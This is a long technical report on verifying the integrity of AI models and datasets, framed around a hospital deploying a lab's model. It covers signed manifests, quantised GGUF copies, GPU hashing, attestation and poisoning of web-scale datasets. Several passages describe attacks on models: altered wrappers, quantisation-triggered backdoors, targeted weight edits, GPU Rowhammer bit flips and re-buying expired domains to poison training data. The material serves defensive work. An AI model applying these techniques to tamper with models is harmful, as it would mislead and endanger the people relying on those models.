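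The lab can't list model.sig in the manifest, because the file doesn't exist until the lab has signed. By default, the OMS tool also skips Git's version-control files. A lab can add to the ignore list, and an example in Sigstore's *model_signing* skips README.md. The documentation describes ignored files as those that do not affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute.

An attacker can change any ignored file without causing verification to fail. For example, an attacker could edit the installation commands in a README, and a hospital employee might copy them. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool now records the ignored files in the signature, so verifiers can skip the same files automatically. The hospital should be wary of ignoring more files just to clear an error, since the error may be the only sign of an attack.

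### When the publisher signs only the weights

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* examines the case where a signature covers the weights but not the wrappers (the scripts that build prompts and format answers) or the configuration metadata. The attacker bundles an unmodified model with an altered wrapper and metadata file, then uploads the bundle for others to find. The hidden behaviour depends on both files, so inspecting either alone is unlikely to reveal it.

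The evaluation covers 15 language and vision-language models. The altered wrappers did only harmless things, such as adding a banner to each answer. The table gives the range of success rates for the five models in the main comparison. Success means the altered behaviour still appeared in the final output.

| Defence | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Signature that leaves out wrapper and metadata | 75–82% |
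| Scanning the metadata | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| Filtering suspicious text | 68–76% |

Checking the partial signature has no effect on the files it leaves out, so it isn't clear why it reduced the success rate. The paper attributes rates below 100% to the way software displays, parses and filters outputs. The drop of 12 to 23 percentage points therefore probably comes from the measurement rather than the signature.

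Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the attack either. Scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on six of the seven benchmarks. On the seventh, image captioning, the score fell by about 11 points because the banner became part of the caption. It recovered fully once the experimenters removed the added text.

According to the paper, signing the whole bundle blocks the attack "by construction". The table of results does not include this defence, but the reasoning is sound, because a hospital that first checks the signature on the whole bundle and the signer's identity will reject the bundle before the altered wrapper runs.

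The paper also proposes a filter that checks the wrapper against a trusted digest each time the model runs. The filter ignores differences in spacing so that harmless reformatting does not block the model. The paper acknowledges that a rule that ignores too much could let through edits that change behaviour. In Python, for example, the number of spaces at the start of a line can determine whether the line runs. OMS avoids this problem by hashing the exact bytes, but any reformatting then requires a new signature.

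The lab's manifest can't cover files that the hospital adds, and some of these affect the model's behaviour. The hospital writes its own standing instructions for the model, chooses the settings for generating text, and may add scripts that connect the model to its records system. It can make a second manifest of everything it deploys and protect that manifest with an HMAC tag.

### Why the lab's signature does not cover a quantised copy

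Even a complete manifest covers only the files the lab released, and many people run other versions, such as quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. At a little over 4 bits per weight, the hospital's 141 GB model shrinks to roughly 40 GB. People who run models on their own computers often download quantised copies as GGUF files, made with the open-source program llama.cpp. Usually someone other than the lab makes these copies.

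The quantised file has different bytes from the original, so its digest is different too. Nobody can recover the original weights from the quantised file, because quantising discards information. Signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step, as Google (2025) recommends, protects the lab's files only until conversion. If the converter verifies the lab's signature and then alters some weights while quantising, the hospital has no reference value with which to detect the change.

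Other conversions also produce files that the original signature does not cover. Merging an adapter into the weights changes their values, and saving unchanged weights in another file format changes the digest even though the model is mathematically identical.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe quantisation as a function with several inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

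Q is the quantised file. The inputs are:

- **W**, the full-precision weights.
- **θ**, the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor (one of the arrays into which a model's weights are grouped).
- **C**, the calibration input, usually an importance matrix. This is a set of statistics, gathered by running the model on sample text, that show which weights matter most.
- **M**, the tokeniser, chat template and other metadata.
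- **E**, the environment, which includes the version of the quantising software, the compiler and the type of processor.

A signature on the original weights covers only W. Honest converters who choose different recipes or importance matrices will produce different files from the same weights, and none will match a digest the lab has signed.

### What 0 of 198 means

Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers of popular GGUF files disclose enough information for an outsider to reproduce the files exactly. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they examined the header of one file and the model card, which is the page describing the model. None of the 198 disclosed everything the test required: the original weights, the software version, any importance matrix and the build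 environment.

The test's design partly explains that result, because GGUF has no standard field for the software version or the build environment, so no file could pass on its header alone. Model cards could have supplied this information, but only 19 named the llama.cpp release, and none gave the compiler, the processor type or the compiler setting that turned out to matter.

The figure therefore measures missing records. It doesn't show that anyone tampered with the files or that they can't be reproduced. For 148 of the 198, only the record of software and environment was missing. This count is generous because, for a fine-tuned model, it accepts the public weights of the parent model. A verifier can also try different environments until a digest matches. Liu and Tsai reproduced the weights of at least three files in the sample without any record of the environment, but nobody has measured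 how much of the whole sample a persistent verifier could reproduce.

### How a compiler setting changes the weights

Running the same llama.cpp quantising program on the same weights can give different results on different machines because of how it rounds. The program divides the weights into small blocks. In a typical 4-bit format, it stores a minimum and a scale for each block and a code from 0 to 15 for each weight. The software that runs the model then computes each weight as the minimum plus the code times the scale.

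In a block with a minimum of −0.15 and a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.025 lies 8.75 steps above the minimum, so it rounds to code 9 and becomes 0.03. If the scale were 0.021, the same weight would lie 8.33 steps above the minimum, round to code 8 and become 0.018.

The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error over the block. When two scales are almost equally good, tiny rounding differences determine which one it picks. Many processors can multiply and add in one operation, rounding only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 if the processor first rounds the product to 5.61, but 0.0088 if it rounds only the final result.

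The compiler decides whether to combine the two operations. For the llama.cpp release that Liu and Tsai tested, the default build combined them on an ARM machine but not on an x86 machine. They quantised the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on both machines in four formats, and the results differed in three. When they set the compiler not to combine the operations, the results matched in all four.

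The setting barely affects quality. In one 4-bit format, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In July 2026, a developer proposed making the setting standard, but llama.cpp had not adopted the proposal by September.

### Repeating the conversion

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight published files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. All came from one publisher, who discloses more than most. The repositories contained full-precision weights and the importance matrix, and the model cards named the llama.cpp release.

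| Information used | Processor | 4-bit files reproduced | 8-bit files reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the card and repository disclose | Either | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The same, plus the exact recipe | ARM, default compiler setting | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same, plus the exact recipe | ARM, operations kept separate | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same, plus the exact recipe | x86, either setting | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

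The model card gives only the name of a format, such as Q4_K_M, and omits the recipe, which is the precision of each tensor. In three of the models, the publisher had stored some tensors at a higher precision than the standard version of that format uses. A verifier can copy the recipe from the header of the published file, which lists the precision of every tensor. With the recipe and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on ARM.

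The 4-bit file that never matched came from an older llama.cpp release, which tailored its code to the processor of the machine that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors. On ARM, two of the 8-bit files failed because each had one tensor containing blocks of zeros, which the two processors stored as different codes for the same values. An exact comparison rejects such a file even though the model would behave identically.

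Further tests gave similar results. None of the publisher's 23 quantised versions of the smallest Qwen model could be reproduced from the published information alone, but all of them could be reproduced on x86 once the recipe was added. For a Granite model from the same publisher, adding the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363. This is good evidence that recent llama.cpp files can be reproducible, but it comes mostly from small models and from a single, unusually open publisher.

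The importance matrix was a greater obstacle. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute it for the smallest model from the same text and the same llama.cpp release, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Whoever converts a model therefore has to publish the matrix itself, and a signed manifest should include its digest.

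### Why a close match is not enough

A hospital that can't reproduce a file exactly might consider accepting one that is nearly the same. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the compiler setting alone changed 0.22% of the 4-bit weights, mostly by very small amounts. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics on the number and size of the differences could distinguish such variation from tampering.

The statistics caught heavy tampering but could miss smaller changes. An attacker could make about 2 million small, evenly scattered changes to the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights without exceeding the variation that a verifier has to allow for. A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai edited only the stored values for one word and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistics detected the edit. The method worked on two of the three prompts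 they tried.

A verifier who rebuilds only a random sample of the weights, like one who hashes only a sample of blocks, will probably miss a small change, so checking that the whole file matches exactly is a much stronger test. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the verifier must rebuild about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block.

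### What an exact match cannot catch

An exact match shows that the converter applied the stated recipe to the stated inputs, but not that the inputs were safe. An attack called Mind the Gap, which other researchers published in 2025, prepares full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantises them. Honest conversion then produces a harmful model, and every honest rebuild matches it. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and did not get a working attack, so their paper adds no evidence about how practical the attack is. If someone had tampered with a model's training, a lab that tested only the full-precision version could sign such weights in good faith.

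The converter usually supplies several of the inputs. It may choose the sample text used to compute the importance matrix, and a digest of the matrix shows only which matrix it used. It also tends to make its own 16-bit GGUF version of the lab's weights before quantising. Liu and Tsai repeated this 16-bit conversion for one model and got an exact match with the published version. A verifier who skips that step has not linked the quantised model to the files the lab signed.

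The chat template needs a separate check. The trial compared only the tensors, because the quantising program writes local file paths into the metadata. The template and tokeniser settings came directly from the published GGUF file, so the trial would have missed a backdoor in the template. The hospital should extract the template and compare it with the one in the lab's signed release.

A faithfully quantised copy can also perform worse than the original, because quantising loses information. Liu and Tsai cite a separate study of 327 GGUF files that found official versions with unnoticed defects. Even if everyone involved is honest, the lab's tests of the full-precision model are weak evidence about a 4-bit copy, so someone has to test the copy itself.

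### Who can vouch for a converted model

The simplest remedy is for the converter to sign its output. The signature identifies the converter and makes later changes to the file detectable, but a dishonest converter can still sign an altered model. The remedy works much better if the lab converts the model itself, because it can then test the 4-bit copy and list it in a signed manifest. The hospital then doesn't have to trust anyone else to have made a faithful copy.

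When a third party does the converting, Liu and Tsai propose that it sign a manifest of every input in the formula, including the environment. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. A hospital could rely on those results without repeating the conversion itself. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file if the hospital checks the log before loading the model.

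This can work on a large scale for ordinary software. Outsiders can now rebuild more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system and get identical files. That took about a decade of engineering, much of it spent removing differences such as timestamps. With quantised models, the differences are in the weights, so developers have to keep the arithmetic constant or record the environment.

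The third remedy is an attestation, a signed statement about how an artefact was made or where it ran. One standard format, SLSA provenance, is meant to let users check that an artefact was built as expected and to let others rebuild it, according to e3-core's *slsa.provenance*. The format can record the importance matrix and the compiler settings but does not require them. Liu and Tsai found no such requirement in any of the signing and attestation specifications they examined.

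An attestation is only as reliable as its signer. CoSAI advises users to decide whether they trust the signer's identity before they check the signature, and to trust that signer less if a claim proves false. Lowering trust afterwards doesn't help with a model the hospital has already used. The hospital can rely less on the converter if the conversion runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The hospital then has to trust the hardware and the quantising program instead. Liu and Tsai would use this only for conversions that nobody can reproduce exactly, which may include some methods that run on graphics processors.

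| Remedy | What the hospital learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The converter signs its output | Who made the copy | The converter altered the weights |
| Others repeat the conversion | The copy follows from the stated inputs | An input was harmful, or nobody can reproduce the file |
| The converter attests to its inputs and tools | What the converter claims it did | The claim is false or leaves out an input |
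| Trusted hardware attests to the conversion | Which program ran on which inputs | An input was harmful, or the hardware has a flaw |

People keep producing attestations, such as security scans and audits, after a model's release. ralphbean argues in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the model's signature should not cover them. If a publisher keeps them in one growing file and the manifest includes that file's digest, every new audit invalidates the model's signature. In a related proposal, *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, each attestation identifies the model by a single digest, so it stays linked to the model when the files move between hubs.

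The same contributor's draft change to the OMS tool, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025), would skip attestation files by default. The developers put it on hold in April 2026 while they worked out a general rule for exclusions.

If the signature doesn't cover attestations, an attacker who controls the hub can delete them unnoticed. The proposed solution is for users to reject any model that lacks the attestations they require. This works for favorable attestations, such as a passed security scan, because a hospital knows to look for them. But a hospital can't require an audit that found a backdoor if it has never heard of the audit, so warnings need another channel, such as a public log or a message from the lab.

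The hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by doing the conversion itself. It downloads the lab's 141 GB of weights, checks the signature, quantises the model on its own server and pins the digest of the result. llama.cpp can do the quantising on an ordinary processor, and nobody else has to reproduce the output. The hospital still has to test the 4-bit copy on its own kind of records, because nobody else has tested that file.

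## Checking very large models as they are loaded

The hospital's software has to hash every byte of the weights to check them, whether they are the lab's originals or a copy the hospital quantised itself. At the roughly 310 MiB per second that Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, 141 GB takes a little over seven minutes. Processors with built-in SHA-256 instructions can be faster. *snaproot* (2026), a paper about recording file digests on a blockchain, reports about 0.8 GB per second on one such processor, which would cut the time to about three minutes.

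The signature check adds only about 0.1 milliseconds, so even a signature algorithm a hundred times slower would make no noticeable difference.

A seven-minute delay hardly matters to a hospital that restarts its server once a month, but it is significant for a cloud service that starts another copy of the model whenever demand rises, or for anyone who follows Gan and Ghodsi's advice to verify before every use.

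### Hashing many blocks at once

SHA-256 must process a file in order, but a computer can hash several files at the same time. With 30 processor cores, each hashing one of the model's 4.67 GB weight files, the job would take about 14 seconds. To keep up, the storage would have to supply nearly 10 GB per second, which many drives cannot do.

A Merkle tree divides the work further, which suits a GPU (graphics processor), since a GPU runs thousands of threads at once. The hospital's weights fill about 17 million blocks of 8,192 bytes, and each block can be hashed separately. Hashing the digests together in pairs up to the root adds only about 2% to the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing proprietary models, uses a flatter design in which the GPU hashes fixed-size chunks in parallel and the CPU then hashes the list of chunk digests.

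The security of a properly built hash tree depends only on the collision resistance of SHA-256. But the hospital cannot use a tree to check the files if the lab signed only whole-file digests.

### Digests that can be added and subtracted

When one block changes, a Merkle tree's owner has to recompute only the digests between that block and the root, but needs the rest of the tree to do so. With homomorphic hashing, anyone can compute the new digest using only the old digest, the old block and the new block.

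Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes one such function, LtHash, which the company used to protect updates to a configuration database. LtHash turns each row, together with its row number, into a list of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, or 2 KB. It adds the lists position by position, dropping any overflow, and the resulting list is the digest of the whole database.

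A toy version with two numbers modulo 100 shows how an update works. Suppose three rows hash to (12, 70), (55, 41) and (60, 3), so the digest is their sum, (27, 14). The second row changes, and its new hash is (8, 90). Subtracting the old hash from the digest and adding the new one gives (80, 63), the same result as adding the hashes of all three current rows. The update takes the same time however many rows there are. The database's owner then signs the new digest, and a subscriber who missed 50 updates can apply them all and check only the latest signature.

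LtHash requires an extra security assumption. *Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems* describes a simpler function of the same type, which starts from a table of random numbers and uses each bit of the input to decide whether to add a particular column. If two different inputs give the same total, subtracting one from the other gives a way to add and subtract some of the columns to get zero. Finding such a combination means finding a short vector in a lattice, which nobody knows how to do efficiently when the columns are long enough. LtHash uses hash outputs as its columns, so its security depends on the difficulty of a similar problem as well as on the underlying hash function.

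Short columns are dangerous because an attacker can make small edits to millions of blocks and look for a combination whose effects cancel. An algorithm from 2002 finds such combinations much faster than an ordinary birthday search. For a 64-byte digest, its running-time formula gives about 2^45 steps, or about ten hours at a billion steps a second. A SHA-1 collision takes far more, about 2^61 steps. For Facebook's 2 KB digest, the same formula gives more than 2^250 steps.

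Repeated items cause another problem. According to the documentation of *lthash-rs 1.0.1*, a Rust implementation of LtHash, adding the same input 2^16 times leaves the digest unchanged, because every 16-bit number returns to its starting value. If a dataset's rows were hashed without an index, an attacker could insert 65,536 copies of one harmful example without changing the digest. Hashing a unique index with each row prevents this.

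### Sentry

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, uses both methods on NVIDIA GPUs. A framework such as PyTorch scatters a model's layers around the GPU's memory, so Sentry keeps a table of where each layer starts and hashes the blocks in place. For GPT2-XL, the largest model in the tests, hashing in place took 54 MB of extra memory. Copying the layers into one continuous stretch before hashing took 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself.

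The main tests used an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. The baseline was Sigstore's ordinary method, which passes the model through one sequential hash on the CPU, a 64-core AMD Threadripper. This method took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, depending on the hash function. Sentry was up to 269 times faster with SHA-3. With SHA-256, which the CPU's special instructions already speed up, Sentry was at most about 30 times faster on the A6000 and up to 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

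These comparisons overstate the GPU's advantage, because a sequential hash leaves most of the CPU's 64 cores idle. A tree hash that used all of them might close much of the gap for SHA-256. The hospital's model also has 44 times as many parameters as GPT2-XL and would not fit on one A6000, so its weights would have to be hashed in parts. Signing a model with a single digest took 8.94 milliseconds, which confirms that the signature adds little time. Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory to sign, which is a poor choice for a lab that could keep the key in a hardware security module and lose almost no time.

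For datasets, Sentry uses LtHash because training software shuffles the examples and a sum does not depend on their order. It keeps a separate running total for each provider. In a test with 50,000 images in batches of 32, authentication took 13% of data-processing time, compared with 41% for the CPU version. Sentry can compare a total with the signed digest only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on every example once. If the check fails, the job has to discard that training.

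Sentry's lattice digest is 64 bytes long, and at that length the attack is estimated to take about 2^45 steps. An attacker could alter some of the hospital's weights, then make about 5 million variants of each of 4 million other blocks by flipping the lowest bits of a few weights, and search for a combination of variants that restores the original total. Nobody seems to have tried this against Sentry, but a lab should choose Sentry's tree-based digests or a much longer lattice digest.

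Gan and Ghodsi's threat model covers tampering on the hub, on the network and on the user's own storage, until the data reaches GPU memory. The check does not detect changes made after it runs. It also does not detect code hidden in a pickle file, because the software has to open the file before there are any weights on the GPU to hash.

### Intel's proposal for GPU verification

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose a similar system that could run on GPUs from several manufacturers. They wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs tuned for Intel GPUs and connected them to PyTorch and to Atlas, a system that records a model's history. If a model is larger than the GPU's memory, the software hashes it one chunk at a time and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes.

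They write that the time to check a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, but they don't give a tested model, a GPU or a CPU baseline for that claim, so it can't be compared with Sentry's results. They also write that a current connection between the computer and the GPU carries 32 GB per second. At that speed, moving the hospital's weights to the GPU takes at least 4.4 seconds, so their figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte could apply only to data already on the GPU.

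Spoczynski and Melara assume a stronger attacker than Gan and Ghodsi do, one who may control the operating system, the storage and the connection to the GPU. Hashing on the GPU doesn't stop such an attacker by itself, because a hostile operating system can report that the check passed. The defence depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology meant to bring the GPU inside a protected area that the operating system cannot alter. Their table lists GPU hashing as available now, and hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as features that must wait for TDX Connect. Until then, the proposal makes checking faster but does not protect against this attacker.

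### How long it takes to start a model server

Hashing is only one part of starting a model, and sometimes a small part. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed the rest in July 2026. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of servers, and KServe is a platform for serving models on it. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, compared three ways of getting a model onto a server:

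- **Image volume.** The model travels as a container image, a package of files that a digest can identify. The server keeps a copy and attaches it directly to the program that runs the model. Kliukovkin wrote this method.
- **Modelcar.** The same image runs as a small helper program next to the model server.
- **Object storage.** A downloader fetches the model's files again at every start.

The tests used files of 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes per parameter. The table gives the median time from start to first prediction for the 140 GB file.

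| Method | First start on a server | Later start on the same server |
|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Modelcar | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Object storage | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

The first start takes twice as long with an image because the server writes the package to disk and then unpacks it, using the same slow disk both times. The tests ran on one cloud machine with its storage service alongside. The files were a tiny model padded with random data, so the times don't include loading real weights onto a GPU.

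Kliukovkin also measured the cost of SHA-256 on the object-storage route.

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download adds no measurable time, because the processor hashes each piece while waiting for the next. Hashing afterwards adds 53%, or about 20 minutes, for the largest files. These files don't fit in the machine's 32 GB of memory, so the software has to read them back from a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. A GPU would not have helped, because the disk sets the speed. The 14 GB model fitted in memory, and hashing it took only 13 seconds.

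Checking the files only on arrival therefore takes the least work, but it leaves them on disk for the longest time without another check. The 11.7-second starts involve the same trade-off, because no program could read 140 GB from that disk that quickly. A later start therefore relies on a check made when the image first arrived, which may not have been made.

### Publishers sign, but few servers check

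Kliukovkin writes that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that enforcing the signature check when a server downloads a model "remains manual". This judgement is based on a review of the available tools, not a count of servers, but it is consistent with the low rate of checking among package managers.

Kubernetes can require a valid signature before it starts a container image, because the request can name the image by its digest. For a model in object storage, the request contains only an address. Kubernetes approves the request before the files arrive, so someone could replace them in between. A tool that Red Hat donated to Sigstore checks the model's signature before the model server starts, but only if an operator has labelled the job for it.

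Kliukovkin proposed to the KServe community that the downloader should check the OMS signature or a pinned digest. The operator would specify the signer, the model's name and, if possible, its version, so that an attacker could not substitute another model from the same lab. Any error, including a missing signature, would stop the server from starting, because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete the signature. The same attacker could keep the server offline, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. This was still a proposal in July 2026.

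### Between the check and the use

Suppose the hospital's software hashes the model's files from 9:00 to 9:07, then reopens them at 9:08 to load them. An intruder who can write to the disk could replace the first weight file after it passes the check. The software would then load the altered file and report that the model is verified. Security engineers call the interval between checking a file and loading it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and it is longer for larger models because they take longer to hash.

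The usual remedy is to read each file only once. The software copies the whole file (4.67 GB, for example) into memory that other programs cannot write to, compares the copy's digest with the one in the signed manifest, and loads the weights from the same copy. Programmers can easily miss this. For example, the sample code in Spoczynski and Melara's paper reads the model file to compute the hash, then passes the file's name to PyTorch, which opens the file again.

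Some software maps the model file into memory and reads each part from disk only when it is needed, perhaps hours after the check. The Linux feature fs-verity handles this case by making the file read-only and checking each block against a Merkle tree as it is read from disk.

Pickle files can run code while loading, so they still need a check before any program opens them. A hospital that wants to check weights on the GPU, as Sentry does, can use safetensors, which stores only numbers and their labels. Alternatively, it can check the file before loading and the weights again afterwards.

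A check before loading works against tampering in storage. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper about planting backdoors in the memory components of language models, includes a verifier that compares every file with a signed manifest. The verifier accepted a full production model and rejected the same model after the attack, identifying exactly the six altered tensors. A check of the stored memory table alone would have missed the changes, because the attack altered only the weights that connect the table to the rest of the model. The paper states that the verifier cannot detect changes made after it has run.

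### Bit flips in a GPU's memory

Weights can change after the software has loaded a verified copy. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of cells very rapidly can drain charge from nearby rows until a bit flips. An attacker who can run an ordinary program on the same GPU can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change another user's memory.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000, which is also the card in Sentry's main tests. They found eight bits that they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested. The attack on a model went as follows:

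1. The attacker hammers their own memory to find a bit that flips.
2. They release the piece of memory containing that bit. The memory manager in the test reuses released memory at once, so the victim's weights land there.
3. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows, which they still hold, until the bit flips.

The attack targeted five image-recognition models with weights in FP16, another 2-byte format. Flipping the top bit of an FP16 exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%, and reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.3% to 0.02%. Flips in less significant bits had almost no effect. The attacker could not choose which weight to hit, but needed only eight attempts on average to ruin a model.

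The attack wrecks a model rather than giving it a hidden behaviour, so the hospital would probably notice quickly. It also worked only when the attacker and the victim shared a GPU and error-correcting memory (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Switching it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which seemed acceptable for stopping the attack.

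A year later, ECC was no longer enough on these cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the rows next to the target more intensely than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in defence. On four GPU models of the same generation, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one error an hour that ECC could detect but not correct, and each one crashed the GPU. A few patterns of two or three flips got corrupted data past ECC, and the researchers used them to gain full control of the host computer, which would also let an attacker replace the program that checks signatures.

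Neither attack flipped any bits on the tested GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which data centres commonly use for large language models. GPUThor also failed on the newer workstation cards tested. A hospital that rents a whole data-centre GPU is therefore at much less risk than one that shares an older workstation card.

### Checking weights while the model runs

To catch memory faults after loading, software could hash the weights in GPU memory every few minutes, which would limit the harm to the answers given since the last good check. *SILK* (2026) proposes an AI chip design that checks a MAC on the weights each time the chip fetches them. A MAC is enough here because the same chip makes and checks the tags. For a model with 500 million parameters, the checks added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for an alternative MAC design.

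Many servers save the intermediate results for text they have already processed, known as the KV cache, and reuse them for other requests that begin the same way. If the hospital puts the same instructions at the start of every request, one flipped bit in the saved results could affect every patient summary, and a check on the weights would not detect it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of the cache when the server saves it and again before each reuse. If the digests differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it.

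### Attestation for a model that runs elsewhere

If the hospital sends its records to a model on the lab's servers, it has no files to hash. The lab could switch to a cheaper quantised copy and the hospital would have no direct way to tell. Hardware attestation can supply some of the missing evidence. In outline, it works like this:

1. The hospital sends a random number, so that the lab cannot reuse an old reply.
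2. On the lab's server, the processor runs the serving program in a protected area and records the program's digest. The program hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the program's digest, the digest of the weights, the random number and a public key that belongs to the protected area.
4. The hospital checks that signature with a certificate from the processor's manufacturer and compares both digests with the values it expects, such as those in an auditor's report.
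5. The hospital encrypts its records with the public key, so that only the attested program can read them.

The processor attests to the program, which then attests to the weights. The hospital therefore needs someone to have inspected the code of the program with this digest and confirmed that it hashes the weights it loads and cannot swap them later.

The GPU has to be inside the protected area too, or the operating system could change the weights on their way to it. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already support this kind of protection. The protection also gives one customer the whole GPU, which rules out the sharing that the 2025 Rowhammer attack needed. The hospital still has to trust the manufacturer, and Spoczynski and Melara list ways to defeat attestation, including altering the firmware and measuring the chip's power use to extract its signing key.

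A lab could instead prove its computations mathematically, without special hardware. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the lab first commits to the weights, and the verifier then demands proofs for a random sample of the calculations. The method handles a model with 70 billion parameters, but the first version stored the weights in a form that took up 560 GB, and loading failed on a machine with 503 GB of memory. A later version needed 387 GB at its peak.

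Sampling also catches cheating only some of the time. If each audit has a 5% chance of hitting an altered calculation, a hundred independent audits would catch the lab with a probability of over 99%. But if the lab combines a hundred requests into one batch to save work and the verifier draws a single sample for the whole batch, that sample counts as only one audit.

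## Datasets collected from the web

A released model is a fixed set of files, but many of the largest image datasets link to images instead of containing them. The non-profit group LAION publishes several of these datasets, which its *Questions, answered* describes as lists of web addresses (URLs), each with the text that accompanied the image. LAION downloaded the images to measure how well they matched the text, then discarded them. Anyone training a model on one of these datasets has to download the images again from the original websites.

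Publishers release lists instead of the images themselves, partly for copyright and privacy reasons and partly because the images take up so much space. The more than five billion images listed in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement for CommonPool, which lists 12.8 billion images.

Two labs that use the same list of links at different times can end up with different data, because websites close, move their images or block downloaders. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 10% of LAION-5B's links dead. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) counted 1.12 billion valid URLs among the 1.39 billion in DataComp-1B, a subset of CommonPool. By April 2026, the crawl described in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for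 Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) had tried 372 million DataComp URLs and downloaded an image from 76% of them. Some dead links are hard to spot because the website returns an error page disguised as an image, as *Theia* (2026) describes for a dataset of disaster photographs.

Publishers also delete entries. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August. It also removed links to images that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children. A web dataset always has missing items, so its integrity check has to tolerate gaps that would mean something had gone wrong in a model's files.

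### Buying an expired domain

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit the delay between listing and downloading. In a medical dataset, the attack might go like this:

1. A publisher finds an X-ray on a clinic's website with the caption "healthy lung", and adds the URL and caption to a public list.
2. The clinic closes and stops paying for its domain name, which goes back on sale.
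3. An attacker sees the URL on the list, buys the domain, and puts an X-ray of a diseased lung at the same URL.
4. A lab downloads the dataset and trains its model on the diseased lung with the caption "healthy lung".

A signature on the list would not reveal this attack, because the attack does not change the list. Attackers cannot edit the captions, but they can choose domains whose captions suit their purpose.

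Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if its name could not be found in any of four lookups, then checked which expired domains were for sale. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
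| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |

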